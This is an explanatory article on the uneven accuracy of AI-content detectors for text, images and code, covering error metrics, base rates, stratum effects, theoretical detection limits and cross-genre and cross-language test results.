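# Uneven accuracy of AI-content detectors, and how to test, use and report them when monitoring AI use

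## What detectors measure, and how an average hides uneven errors

AI-content detectors are classifiers that score how likely a text, an image or a piece of code is to have come from a generative model. Universities run them on essays, publishers on submissions and platforms on uploads, and researchers use them to estimate how much of a body of writing AI produced. Users want to know whether a person, a model or both made the item. A detector works only from the finished item, and it measures how closely that item resembles typical model output. Resemblance indicates origin more reliably for some languages, genres, art styles and groups of writers than for others, so a detector's error rates vary with the content.

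Most detectors give each item a single numerical score. If the score is above a set threshold, the detector flags the item, meaning that it classes the item as AI-made.

### How detectors arrive at a score

Many text detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so it can be run over an existing text to record how probable each actual token was. The average negative logarithm of those probabilities is the text's log-perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable. Model output tends to have lower perplexity than human prose, but low perplexity alone is a poor test. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The model's answer was natural given the prompt,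 but a detector does not have the prompt, and without it the answer's perplexity was well above the average for human text.

Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are under the other on the same text. An odd subject raises both quantities, so the ratio stays fairly steady. People's word choices raise the numerator more than the denominator, so a low ratio points to a machine. (Flipping the sign makes high scores the suspicious ones.) The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it. It wrongly flagged the US Constitution, which scored 0.76 because models have seen it so often that they predict it almost word for word. Methods like this are called "zero-shot"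 because they aren't trained on labelled examples, though *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text, notes that they typically still need labelled data for calibration.

To build a trained classifier, a developer instead takes a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, feeds it many texts labelled human or AI, and adjusts it until its output, a number between 0 and 1, separates the two groups. The model may learn any difference between the groups, including topic or format, so its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of examples. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained the same RoBERTa model on two collections and tested both versions on 1,199 human news articles, each cut to about 150 words. The version trained on question-and-answer pairs wrongly flagged 520 of them as AI, while the version trained on a more varied collection flagged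 one.

Detectors also disagree with each other. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 off-the-shelf detectors on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were widely used. The share flagged ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that uses the probability rank of each token.

Image detectors look for traces that generation leaves in the pixels. Many generators enlarge a small internal representation into a full picture, which can leave faint regular patterns. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image into its spatial frequencies, shows these patterns as spikes. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes this method and notes that JPEG compression, blurring and resizing can weaken or remove the traces. Other detectors, including some surveyed in *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from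 Real Images* (2026), rebuild the image with a diffusion model and measure the reconstruction error. Still others use a classifier trained on features from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, to find signs of generation that aren't specific to one generator. This has only partly worked. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that when a model repaints part of a real photograph, general-purpose detectors respond to a trace that the model's decoder spreads over the whole picture and fail to locate the repainted part.

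Code detectors use the same two methods as text detectors. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) points out that the trained ones rely on having labelled code in the same language and style as the code being tested. Predictability is hard to use as a signal in code because grammar determines so many of the tokens. In Python, "in" tends to follow "for" whether a person or a model wrote the code, yet perplexity gives that token the same weight as any other. This example comes from *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025), which studies the related problem of whether a given piece of code was in a model's training data.

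### Watermarks and signed metadata

All these methods work on finished content without any help from its maker, whereas watermarks and signed metadata exist only if someone added them. A watermark is a statistical signal that the generator embeds while producing the content, for instance by favoring words that fit a secret pattern, which a matching test can detect. Signed metadata is a record of how a file was made, attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that makes later tampering with the record detectable.

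A mark can be strong evidence when it is present. *Sem-Detect* (2026) notes that some watermarking schemes have provable guarantees on false positives, but that watermarking requires control over generation, which limits its use when the source model is unknown. A missing mark shows very little. Gloaguen and colleagues tested several popular model services in 2025 and found no strong evidence of watermarks, according to *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026). Taking a screenshot can also remove metadata.

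The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers provenance tracking and synthetic content detection in separate appendices of its 2024 report on synthetic content. Others use "detection" more loosely. For example, the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*, also counts searching for metadata and watermarks as detection, so a buyer has to ask whether a product tracks provenance or performs detection in NIST's narrower sense.

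### The measures of error

Testers measure a detector's accuracy on a set of items whose origin they know. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that the detector flags. The true positive rate (TPR), which papers also call recall, sensitivity or power, is the share of AI-made items that it flags. Neither rate depends on how many AI-made items the set contains.

Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact AI-made, does depend on that. The true share of AI-made items in a population is its prevalence, or base rate, and

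precision = (prevalence × TPR) ÷ (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR).

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, as results from Morloher and colleagues' better RoBERTa detector show. On a set of 2,000 human and 2,000 AI-made Wikipedia introductions, it flagged 1,744 of the AI-made ones (a TPR of 87%) and 339 of the human ones (an FPR of 16.95%), for a precision of 84%. With the same two rates and a prevalence of 5%, precision would be 21%, and about four in five flagged texts would be human-written.

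Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, so it depends on the test set's mix of AI-made and human items as well as on the two rates. The news test had three AI-made articles for every human one. The RoBERTa version that flagged 43% of the human articles had an accuracy of 89% there, because it caught nearly all the AI-made ones. The version that flagged only one human article had an accuracy of 61%. A buyer who went by accuracy would have picked the first version, even though it wrongly flagged far more human articles. Papers on code detection still report mainly accuracy, according to *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026).

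Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and the TPR, so a detector wrongly flags fewer human authors but misses more AI-made items. Many classifiers have a default threshold of 0.5, but a score above it doesn't necessarily mean that an item is more likely than not to be AI-made; *SENTRA* (2025) calls the value arbitrary. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) applied 0.5 to twelve detectors in *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million generated texts, and got FPRs from 0.00% to 99.3% on the same human documents. A threshold can also become less suitable when the content changes. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) tested an image detector trained on one generator's output on pictures from others, including Midjourney. The scores of the AI-made images shifted toward "real", and the detector missed many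 of them.

To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not show how many human authors will be flagged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the number of human texts above a fixed threshold may rise steeply. In Morloher and colleagues' results, two detectors had nearly equal AUROCs on different kinds of text, but their FPRs differed by a factor of about 200. A smaller detector had an AUROC of 0.896 on news and flagged one human article in 1,199, while the RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.908 on Wikipedia and flagged 339 human introductions in 2,000.

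The AUROC also averages over every possible FPR, including rates too high for anyone to accept, an objection raised in *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025). Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability-based detector, on human texts that a model had rewritten. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.874, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, it caught only 31% of the rewritten ones, compared with 91% of texts that a model had written from scratch. (Testers decide whether a rewritten human draft counts as AI-made, and a reported TPR means little until they state their choice.) Hans and colleagues likewise found that AUROC often does not correlate with the TPR at FPRs below 1%, the range that matters most where a false flag does serious harm.

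### Why the average misleads

A stratum is a subset of content whose error rates a tester measures separately, such as short texts, Russian news or oil paintings. The overall FPR is the average of the strata's FPRs, each weighted by that stratum's share of the human-made items. Take 10,000 human texts, of which 9,000 lie in a stratum with an FPR of 0.5% and 1,000 in one with an FPR of 10%:

overall FPR = (0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.45%.

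That comes to 145 false flags, 45 in the large stratum and 100 in the small one, so a tenth of the writers receive more than two thirds of them. The 1.45% average is correct, but it is higher than the large stratum's rate and much lower than the small one's.

Precision has the same problem. Suppose we add 500 AI-made texts, split nine to one between the strata as before, and the detector catches 90% of them in each stratum.

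| Stratum | Human texts | False flags | AI-made texts | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 9,000 | 45 | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| Small | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 31% |
| Both together | 10,000 | 145 | 500 | 450 | 76% |

Overall, three flags in four are right. In the small stratum, more than two in three are wrong.

The weights come from the test set, and a user's material may have a different mix. If half the human texts came from the small stratum, the same detector with the same threshold would have an overall FPR of 5.25%. A vendor's figure can therefore be correct for its test set and still not predict the rate a customer will see. Headline accuracy, a single figure averaged over all the strata in a test set, has the same weakness. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought a case against the detector seller Workado over an advertised accuracy figure.

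### Three uses of a result

How much these errors matter depends on what the user does with the result. Accusing someone, such as a student or a job applicant, is the most demanding use. False positives do the harm here, so the user needs to know the precision for the stratum that person's work belongs to. A teacher who relies on the 76% in the table would badly misjudge a student in the small stratum. Dugan and colleagues oppose any disciplinary or punitive use of detectors until better evaluation standards are widely adopted.

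When a detector is used to label items, either kind of error can make a label false. An "AI-generated" tag on a painter's own work is a false positive, and the reliability of such a tag depends on precision. A statement that a photograph is authentic is false if the detector missed an AI-made picture, so the TPR in that stratum matters most for such statements. Filtering also depends on the TPR. Morloher and colleagues consider a detector that misses more than half of AI-made text highly problematic for removing synthetic spam, even if it almost never flags human writing.

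The remaining use is to estimate how much of a population is AI-made, without relying on the verdict for any single item. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) did this with Binoculars and the commercial detector GPTZero. The share of items flagged equals prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR, so an analyst who knows both rates for that population can correct for the detector's errors, even if they are not especially rare. The danger is that the analyst has a rate wrong or doesn't notice that it has changed. With no AI-made text, the detector in the example would still flag 1.45% of the collection. If the small stratum then grew from a tenth of the texts to a fifth, the flagged share would rise to 2.4%, and an analyst who watched only the total would report a rise in AI use that had not happened.

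## Why a detector's errors cluster in some kinds of content

A detector's errors cluster for several reasons. Some people write prose that is as predictable as a model's. Developers train detectors on some kinds of content and leave out others. In many datasets, the human and AI texts come from different sources, so a detector can learn to recognize the source rather than AI writing. Better data can do a lot to fix the last two problems. Researchers disagree about how much a better detector can help where people and models write alike.

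### Predictable human writing

Language models produce unusually regular text. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), model-written texts compressed to a smaller fraction of their original size than human ones, a sign that they contain more repeated patterns. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives several reasons why people's prose can be regular too. Second-language writers may keep to words and constructions they know well, technical fields have stock phrasings, and careful writers remove their own oddities. He cites a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of a set of essays by learners of English. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now contributed to the wording.

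Smirnov (2026) found in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that trained classifiers also come to rely on predictability, although they aren't explicitly trained to measure it. He started with ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, before any training as a detector. A simple linear classifier using ELECTRA's internal representation of each text reached an AUROC of 0.752 on the output of unfamiliar generators, where guessing gives 0.5. Full training on labelled examples raised this only to 0.831, so about three quarters of the detector's above-chance performance on new generators was present before that training.

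Smirnov then changed how predictable texts were. When he raised a model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, 86 of 100 AI texts that the detector had caught earlier now passed as human. Light grammar corrections to essays by non-native writers raised the essays' detector scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale. At its default threshold, the ELECTRA detector flagged 33.5% of a set of *New York Times* journalism and 70% of a set of formal essays by native English speakers.

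Some detectors largely avoid this bias against formal writing. A sound test compares how likely a model is to produce a text with how likely a person is to produce it. A detector that measures only predictability omits the comparison with a person, so it treats any fluent, formal text as suspicious. Smirnov measured how often a detector rated a formal human text as more AI-like than an informal human one, with 0.5 meaning no preference. The rate was 0.907 for a method based on the probability rank of each token, 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT. The last two adjust for how predictable a given passage should be. Detectors that are fairer to formal writing can miss more AI text, however. In one of Smirnov's comparisons, Binoculars caught 16% of the text from new generators, while a trained classifier caught 97% at the same false positive rate.

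Smirnov argues that this trade-off is built into detectors that must recognize unfamiliar generators. He tried six families of fixes, and none removed the false flags on formal writing while preserving detection of new generators. When set to catch 90% of new generators' output, the ELECTRA detector flagged 69% of formal human essays from a collection it had not seen, compared with 13% within a familiar domain. His proof assumes that a detector's scores for human texts depend only on predictability, so it doesn't cover detectors that use other signals. He found that training on labelled examples of formal human writing avoids the trade-off, but a developer would need such examples for every population.

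### Gaps in the training data

Human writing has no single statistical profile. Schnell's examples include a mathematician proving a lemma, a child writing in an exam and a novelist on the fifteenth version of a paragraph. AI writing also varies with the model, the prompt and any later editing. A trained detector's scores may be far off for kinds of text that its developer did not collect, and testing it on familiar kinds will not reveal these errors.

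Training a detector on the kind of writing it will check can greatly reduce its errors. Schnell describes a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardized admissions test. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the researchers found no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' result, because Liang's team tested general-purpose detectors on essays from other collections.

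Adjusting a detector for one population can shift its errors to another. When Smirnov calibrated a detector on formal essays, the share it wrongly flagged fell from 68% to 42%. More aggressive training on such essays could raise another population's false-positive rate to as high as 80%.

### Sources that give the class away

Researchers usually take human texts from websites and archives and generate the AI texts themselves. The two groups then differ in topic, format and traces left by the collection software, and a classifier trained on them may rely on any of these differences.

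Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, found that simple patterns were enough to identify 98.5% of the texts by Claude, Anthropic's model, in the widely used DetectRL benchmark. Most of these texts opened with a phrase such as "Here is", left over from the model's reply to the researcher, and some were refusals to do the task. A RoBERTa detector trained on these texts used the phrases as a shortcut. In one abstract that Dingfelder and Riess examined, words from the opening phrase were among the ten tokens that most influenced the verdict. Adding such a phrase to the start of a human text also made the detector more likely to flag it. The shortcut improves the detector's results on the benchmark but doesn't help it detect an AI-written essay if the student has deleted the opening phrase.

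### One origin, different scores

Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, measured how much detector scores change when a text's origin stays the same. The 1,882 Russian documents in his collection included 803 human texts published before 2022 and 1,079 texts written by four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote two texts for each of the same 45 tasks under each of three sets of instructions: a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief to avoid features typical of machine text. This let him compare texts by the same model on the same task that differed only in the instructions.

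He scored the texts with a style index whose weights he had fixed in advance and a classifier trained on 22 style features. He also measured each text's predictability under an open Russian language model and asked a "judge" model to rate the texts against written criteria. The table shows how the average score changed relative to the neutral brief. A positive number means the texts looked more machine-like.

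| Scoring procedure | Brief to avoid machine-like features | Strict editorial brief |
|---|---|---|
| Style index (0 to 100) | −1.77 | +3.28 |
| Trained classifier (0 to 1), on texts for search engines only | −0.094 | +0.052 |
| Predictability (average log-probability per token) | −0.114 | −0.013, indistinguishable from zero |
| Judge model (0 to 100) | +0.52 | +0.51, not significant after correction for multiple tests |

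All four scores shifted under the brief to avoid machine-like features, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. But the texts scored as less machine-like on three procedures and more machine-like on the judge. The judge's result is weak evidence, because 86% of its scores fell on just two values and its three runs on the same document differed by 4.8 points on average, about nine times the shift in its score. Kirichenko had also seen the style index's result before he specified the other three procedures in detail.

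The style index gives firmer evidence that the choice of features matters. Removing its formatting features changed its shift from −1.77 to +2.03, so the same texts went from looking less machine-like to looking more machine-like. Kirichenko also retrained the classifier without those features, and its shift became indistinguishable from zero.

He next tested how well the source alone could separate the classes. A classifier given only an identifier for each text's source reached a median AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.997 for the classifier that used 22 style features. But at the fixed threshold of 0.5, the source-only classifier's median FPR was 100%, because human texts from an unfamiliar website scored above the threshold, though still below the AI texts. No source in the collection supplied both human and AI texts, so we can't tell from the style classifier's high AUROC how well it would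 work on a single website that publishes both.

The style classifier had picked up an artifact of how Kirichenko collected the texts. Faulty extraction from web pages had duplicated sentences in some human documents, including a line from a cookie notice. After he corrected most of these errors, 17 human documents still had many repeated sentences, while none of the AI documents had any. The classifier treated uneven similarity between neighboring sentences as a human trait, and repetition increases that unevenness. When Kirichenko lengthened 60 documents by duplicating sentences, 109 of 464 verdicts flipped, all of them to "human".

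Gaps in the training data also raised error rates. Kirichenko divided the collection in 18 ways, each time testing the classifier on material absent from its training data. The median FPR was 3.8%, but the FPR reached 31% when he left out template-based web copy written for search engines, because the remaining human writing in the training data was all free-form prose. In that test the classifier wrongly flagged 38% of the human web copy and 52% of the scientific papers. Scientific papers generally had a relatively high FPR (median 6.6%), but every text he had marked as formal was a scientific paper, so he couldn't separate the effect of formality from that of genre.

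Formatting could also reverse a verdict. Kirichenko removed the marks for bold type from one AI-made document and left its 14,485 characters of text unchanged. The software that prepared documents for the classifier had used those marks to identify headings, so it now treated some headings as ordinary prose, and its count of bold passages fell from 76 to zero. Before the change, six versions of the classifier each gave the document a probability of at least 0.97 of being AI-made. Afterwards, none gave more than 0.23. This was an extreme case, since the same change flipped only about 2.3% of verdicts across the 60 documents. Still, a publisher could change some verdicts by changing its page template, even if the text stayed the same.

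### Overlap and the earlier impossibility results

A developer can remove giveaway phrases, repair extraction errors and add missing genres, but if a person and a model would write the same text, no analysis of that text can show which of them wrote it. Total variation distance measures how much two sources of text differ. For example, a student and a model each have some probability of writing any given essay. For any set of essays, the student's total probability may differ from the model's, and the total variation distance is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources write every essay with the same probability and 1 if no essay could come from both.

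The essays that a detector flags form one such set. The model's total probability for that set is the detector's TPR, and the student's is the FPR, so

TPR − FPR ≤ total variation distance.

This inequality holds for every detector that sees only the text, including one built with perfect knowledge of both sources. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used it to show that the AUROC can't exceed ½ + D − D²/2, where D is the distance. At a distance of 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. A TPR of 90% with an FPR of 1% requires a distance of at least 0.89.

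They argued that detection would become harder as models came closer to human writing. Their evidence was limited because they found the true distance between model and human text "extremely challenging" to estimate. They instead used small artificial sequences and text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, replacing every token in the GPT-2 text with one of five group labels. Larger models came closer to the original data in both experiments. But grouping tokens hides differences between texts, so the distance between the grouped texts can be much smaller than the real one.

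Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector may have more than one text to work with, such as all the posts from a social media account. If the texts are independent and come from the same source, the distance between the human and AI collections approaches 1 as the number of texts grows, as long as the two sources differ at all. The number needed grows roughly with 1/D², so halving D, the distance between the two sources, requires about four times as many texts. This does little to help a teacher with one essay, although a longer essay can contain more evidence. Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. One describes what happens as the sources move closer together, and the other describes how much evidence is needed to exploit the remaining difference.

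### Garland's three bounds

Both papers compared a model with a single distribution of human writing. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applied the inequality to a university, where each student has a different distribution that the assessor doesn't know. For any one student, it can be rearranged as

that student's FPR ≥ TPR − that student's distance from AI output.

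Suppose that a certain share of students write within a distance δ of AI output. Each of them has an FPR of at least TPR − δ. The other students' FPRs can't be below zero, so across all students

average FPR ≥ share of close students × (TPR − δ).

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 from AI text, and the detector has a true positive rate of 80%. Its average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submit one essay that they wrote themselves, the detector will wrongly flag at least 750 essays on average.

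A university might instead promise that no student will face an FPR above some limit. That promise must also hold for the student whose writing is closest to AI output, so

TPR ≤ the promised limit + the closest student's distance.

With a limit of 1% and a closest student at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-made essays.

The same reasoning works for a group, such as second-language writers or students on one degree program. Pool the group's writing and treat it as a single source. Then

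the group's average FPR ≥ TPR − the pooled writing's distance from AI output.

For instance, if the pooled distance were 0.3, a detector with a TPR of 80% would wrongly flag at least half of the group's essays. Garland also expects distances to depend on the assignment. A 500-word summary of a set article leaves little room for variation, whether a student or a model writes it, while a personal reflection lets students differ more from the model and from each other.

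### What the bounds leave open

Garland's proofs are sound, but they put little limit on error rates when human and AI writing are far apart. With a TPR of 80% and a distance of 0.9, the minimum FPR is −10%, which is no restriction. The conclusions therefore depend on how many students write like AI and how closely their writing resembles its output, both of which Garland calls "empirically unknown". Garland chose the example's numbers to reproduce error rates of the size that other studies had reported, so the 7.5% illustrates the formula but isn't independent evidence that overlap causes those errors.

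Garland argues that small distances are plausible, partly because the detectors Liang and colleagues tested flagged most of the learners' essays. But a poor detector can flag writing that a better one would easily recognize as human, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest this happens.

Garland's other argument wrongly treats estimates of about 0.2 to 0.4 for the distance between older models and human writing as a whole as an upper limit for the students closest to AI output. As Garland's appendix shows, a group's pooled distance can't be greater than the average distance of its members, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, while one student always uses the first style and another always uses the second. Each student is at a distance of 0.5 from the model, yet their pooled writing matches it exactly. A small pooled distance still guarantees a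 high average FPR for the group, but it does not show that any individual writes like the model.

The inequality is more useful for setting a minimum distance, since the distance must be at least TPR − FPR. A high TPR and a low FPR together prove that it is large. In Perrone and Romano's test on texts that a model had written from scratch, Fast-DetectGPT had a TPR of 91% at an FPR of 1%, so the distance between those texts and the human ones was at least 0.90, leaving sampling error aside. If the detector achieved the same rates on a university's students, Garland's premise would be false there, because with 10% of students within a distance of 0.05, the average FPR would be at least 8.6%. An FPR of 1% means that at most 0.01 ÷ (0.91 − 0.05), or about 1.2%, of students could be that close.

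A detector's poor results don't prove that two sources of text are close. Fast-DetectGPT's TPR of 31% on rewritten human texts shows a distance of at least 0.30, but the true distance could be much larger, and a better detector might reveal it. Garland also acknowledges that, although a classifier's accuracy can show that two sources are far apart, its failure can't show that they are close unless the classifier is nearly as good as any could be.

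Even good results apply only to the generators, prompts and human writers in the test. A new model or a different assignment could make human and AI text more alike. The results are also averages, so a stratum with an FPR of 1% could include one student in a hundred whose every essay the detector flags. Garland's limit for the closest student may therefore still apply. To rule this out, a university would need many essays of known origin from each student.

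Garland concludes that better engineering can't overcome the constraint that a diverse population creates. This is true of the minimum FPR that overlap imposes at a given TPR, as long as the detector is given only one finished text. But a detector's actual FPR may be far above that minimum, and better training data, cleaner test sets and better methods can reduce the difference. Drafts or further samples of a student's writing can lower the minimum itself, because they give the assessor more evidence. A high FPR in one stratum doesn't show how much of the error is avoidable. Garland advises universities to measure each subgroup's FPR directly instead of trying to estimate distances.

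## Testing text across languages, genres and lengths

To measure a detector's errors directly, a tester first has to decide which kinds of text to score separately, because error rates vary with genre, language, length and whether a model has edited the text. The best commercial detectors now make few errors on ordinary English prose of a few hundred words. Large errors occur mostly on languages the developer did not train for, very short texts, and human drafts that a model has polished.

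### Genre

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages from six everyday genres, all written before 2020. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Three of the detectors were commercial: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The fourth was an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. For each detector and genre, the researchers chose the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR, which gave these FPRs:

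| Genre | Average length (words) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 51.8% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 64.9% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 77.8% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.1% |
| Novels | 967 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53.2% |

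At these thresholds, Pangram caught at least 98% of each model's passages in every genre, Originality.ai at least 95% and GPTZero at least 93%. The 78% figure comes from the worst genre for one detector, which was trained on the output of a 2019 model, although the university's research brief on the study, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), applies it to open-source detectors in general.

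Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test, which makes all four detectors look more accurate than they are. The best threshold for Originality.ai was 0.003 on novels and 0.72 on résumés. Using 0.5 for everything would have given an FPR of only 0.1%, but would have missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages.

Jabarian and Imas also set a "policy cap", the maximum FPR a user will accept, and compared how much AI text each detector caught within it. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. On 1,992 passages, that cap allows about ten false flags. They also tried a cap of 0.01%, but a sample this size can't verify such a low rate. The zeros in the table are uncertain too, because a detector with a true FPR of 1.5% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 192 résumés.

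A later test by the research organization Epoch AI covered blogs, fiction and scientific writing, with 495 human passages by 99 authors. According to the news site The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. All three missed at most 0.7% of AI text written from simple prompts, but they missed far more when the model imitated a particular author's style. Originality.ai did better in a test by the Authors Guild, an organization of American writers. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Originality.ai and Pangram reliably recognized the human texts, while some other detectors got every text wrong. The test shows little about TPR, because a detector that never flags anything would also have passed.

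Open detectors vary more between genres. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven of them on datasets their developers had not used for training or evaluation. At an FPR of 1%, Binoculars caught 75% of AI-written peer reviews, 70% of English answers to questions, 48% of scientific abstracts and 38% of English summaries. LogRank, which uses the probability rank of each token, caught 75% of the summaries but only 7% of the answers. A buyer who compared these two detectors on only one genre could easily pick the wrong one for another.

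Some of this variation may come from length. The human abstracts averaged 2,082 tokens and the AI abstracts 428, while the human summaries were shorter than the AI summaries. Each 1% threshold also depends on only five of 500 human texts.

RAID, the 2024 benchmark by Dugan and colleagues, showed that a detector can fail badly outside familiar genres. With thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, a trained detector called RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its movie reviews. Raising the default threshold of 0.5 to a stricter round number, such as 0.95, does not reliably fix the high FPRs that some detectors had on RAID. RAID's figures, reprinted in *Who Writes What* (2025), show that this change cut Fast-DetectGPT's FPR from 23.2% to 1.7%, but another detector, LLMDet, still flagged 75.3% of human texts.

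RAID's TPRs are now mainly of historical interest because its generators date from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) gives newer results at an FPR of 1%. Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% of news texts by Llama 2 13B but 2% of those by GPT-5-Chat. In fiction, it caught 95% of texts by Llama 3 8B and 3% of those by GPT-4.1 mini. Changing the generator mattered far more than changing the genre, so testers comparing genres should use the same current models for all of them.

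A detector may flag one genre more often than another because more of its recent texts were written with AI, so different flag rates don't prove that the detector is biased. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% in chemistry and 15.2% in theology. The paper concludes that the detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. But neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, 74 of which were in theology. If theological prose itself caused the flags, Pangram should have flagged about 20 of those 74 at the later rate. Greater use of AI by recent theologians is a simpler explanation, although human style may also have changed.

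None of these tests covers legal prose, and only RAID includes poetry. A court or a poetry magazine would therefore need its own test.

### Language and script

Commercial vendors support only some languages. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, checked their support pages in October 2026. Turnitin's AI detection covered seven languages and returned no report for any other, while Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Originality.ai did not list Kazakh. Free detectors will score text in any language, so Ozaman tested several on Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT and on passages by current models. The table shows a selection of the results, and its last column gives the FPR on human passages cut to their first 50 words.

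| Detector | FPR | TPR | FPR at 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR RoBERTa (English-trained) | 81.4% | 52.2% | 14.2% |
| Desklib DeBERTa (English-trained) | 59.3% | 68.6% | 82.0% |
| Fakespot RoBERTa (English-trained) | 25.5% | 35.2% | 87.6% |
| HC3 RoBERTa (English-trained) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars using Gemma 4, calibrated on Kazakh | 0.8% | 50.3% | 3.0% |
| Binoculars using Qwen3, calibrated on Kazakh | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
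| mDeBERTa, trained on Kazakh, threshold 0.5 | 7.6% | 100.0% | 24.4% |

TMR flagged human passages more often than AI ones. HC3 flagged no passages, human or AI, so a test on human text alone would have shown no errors. If 5% of submissions were AI-made, 93% of Fakespot's flags would be on human-written work. Ozaman reset the English-trained detectors' thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1% on Kazakh text, but none of them then caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages.

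Training on Kazakh worked much better. The mDeBERTa classifier almost always ranked AI passages above human ones, with an AUROC of 0.998, but its default threshold flagged too many human passages. After calibration, it caught only 47% and 63% of the passages by two models built for Kazakh, whose output was not in its training data. Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet, and no detector's calibrated threshold worked on AI text in the new alphabet until Ozaman converted the texts to a common script.

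Some of the human passages were also flawed. In a fresh sample of 52, Ozaman judged only 33 valid, because others were truncated or read like machine translation. TMR still flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages, so the flawed ones don't fully account for the worst results.

Larger benchmarks also show that trained detectors work less well in new languages. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3.46 million texts in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese for *DetectRL-X*. Trained classifiers did best overall, but lost more accuracy than statistical detectors on languages absent from their training data. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) found that detectors trained on Central European languages worked best on those languages and were least affected by attempts to disguise AI text.

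Wu and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and TPR, averaged over the human and AI classes. This average can look good even when a detector catches few AI texts. A detector that flags nothing scores about 33% on a balanced test set. Binoculars, with its threshold set for an FPR of 1%, scored 60.5% on the cross-language test, which corresponds to catching roughly three in ten AI texts.

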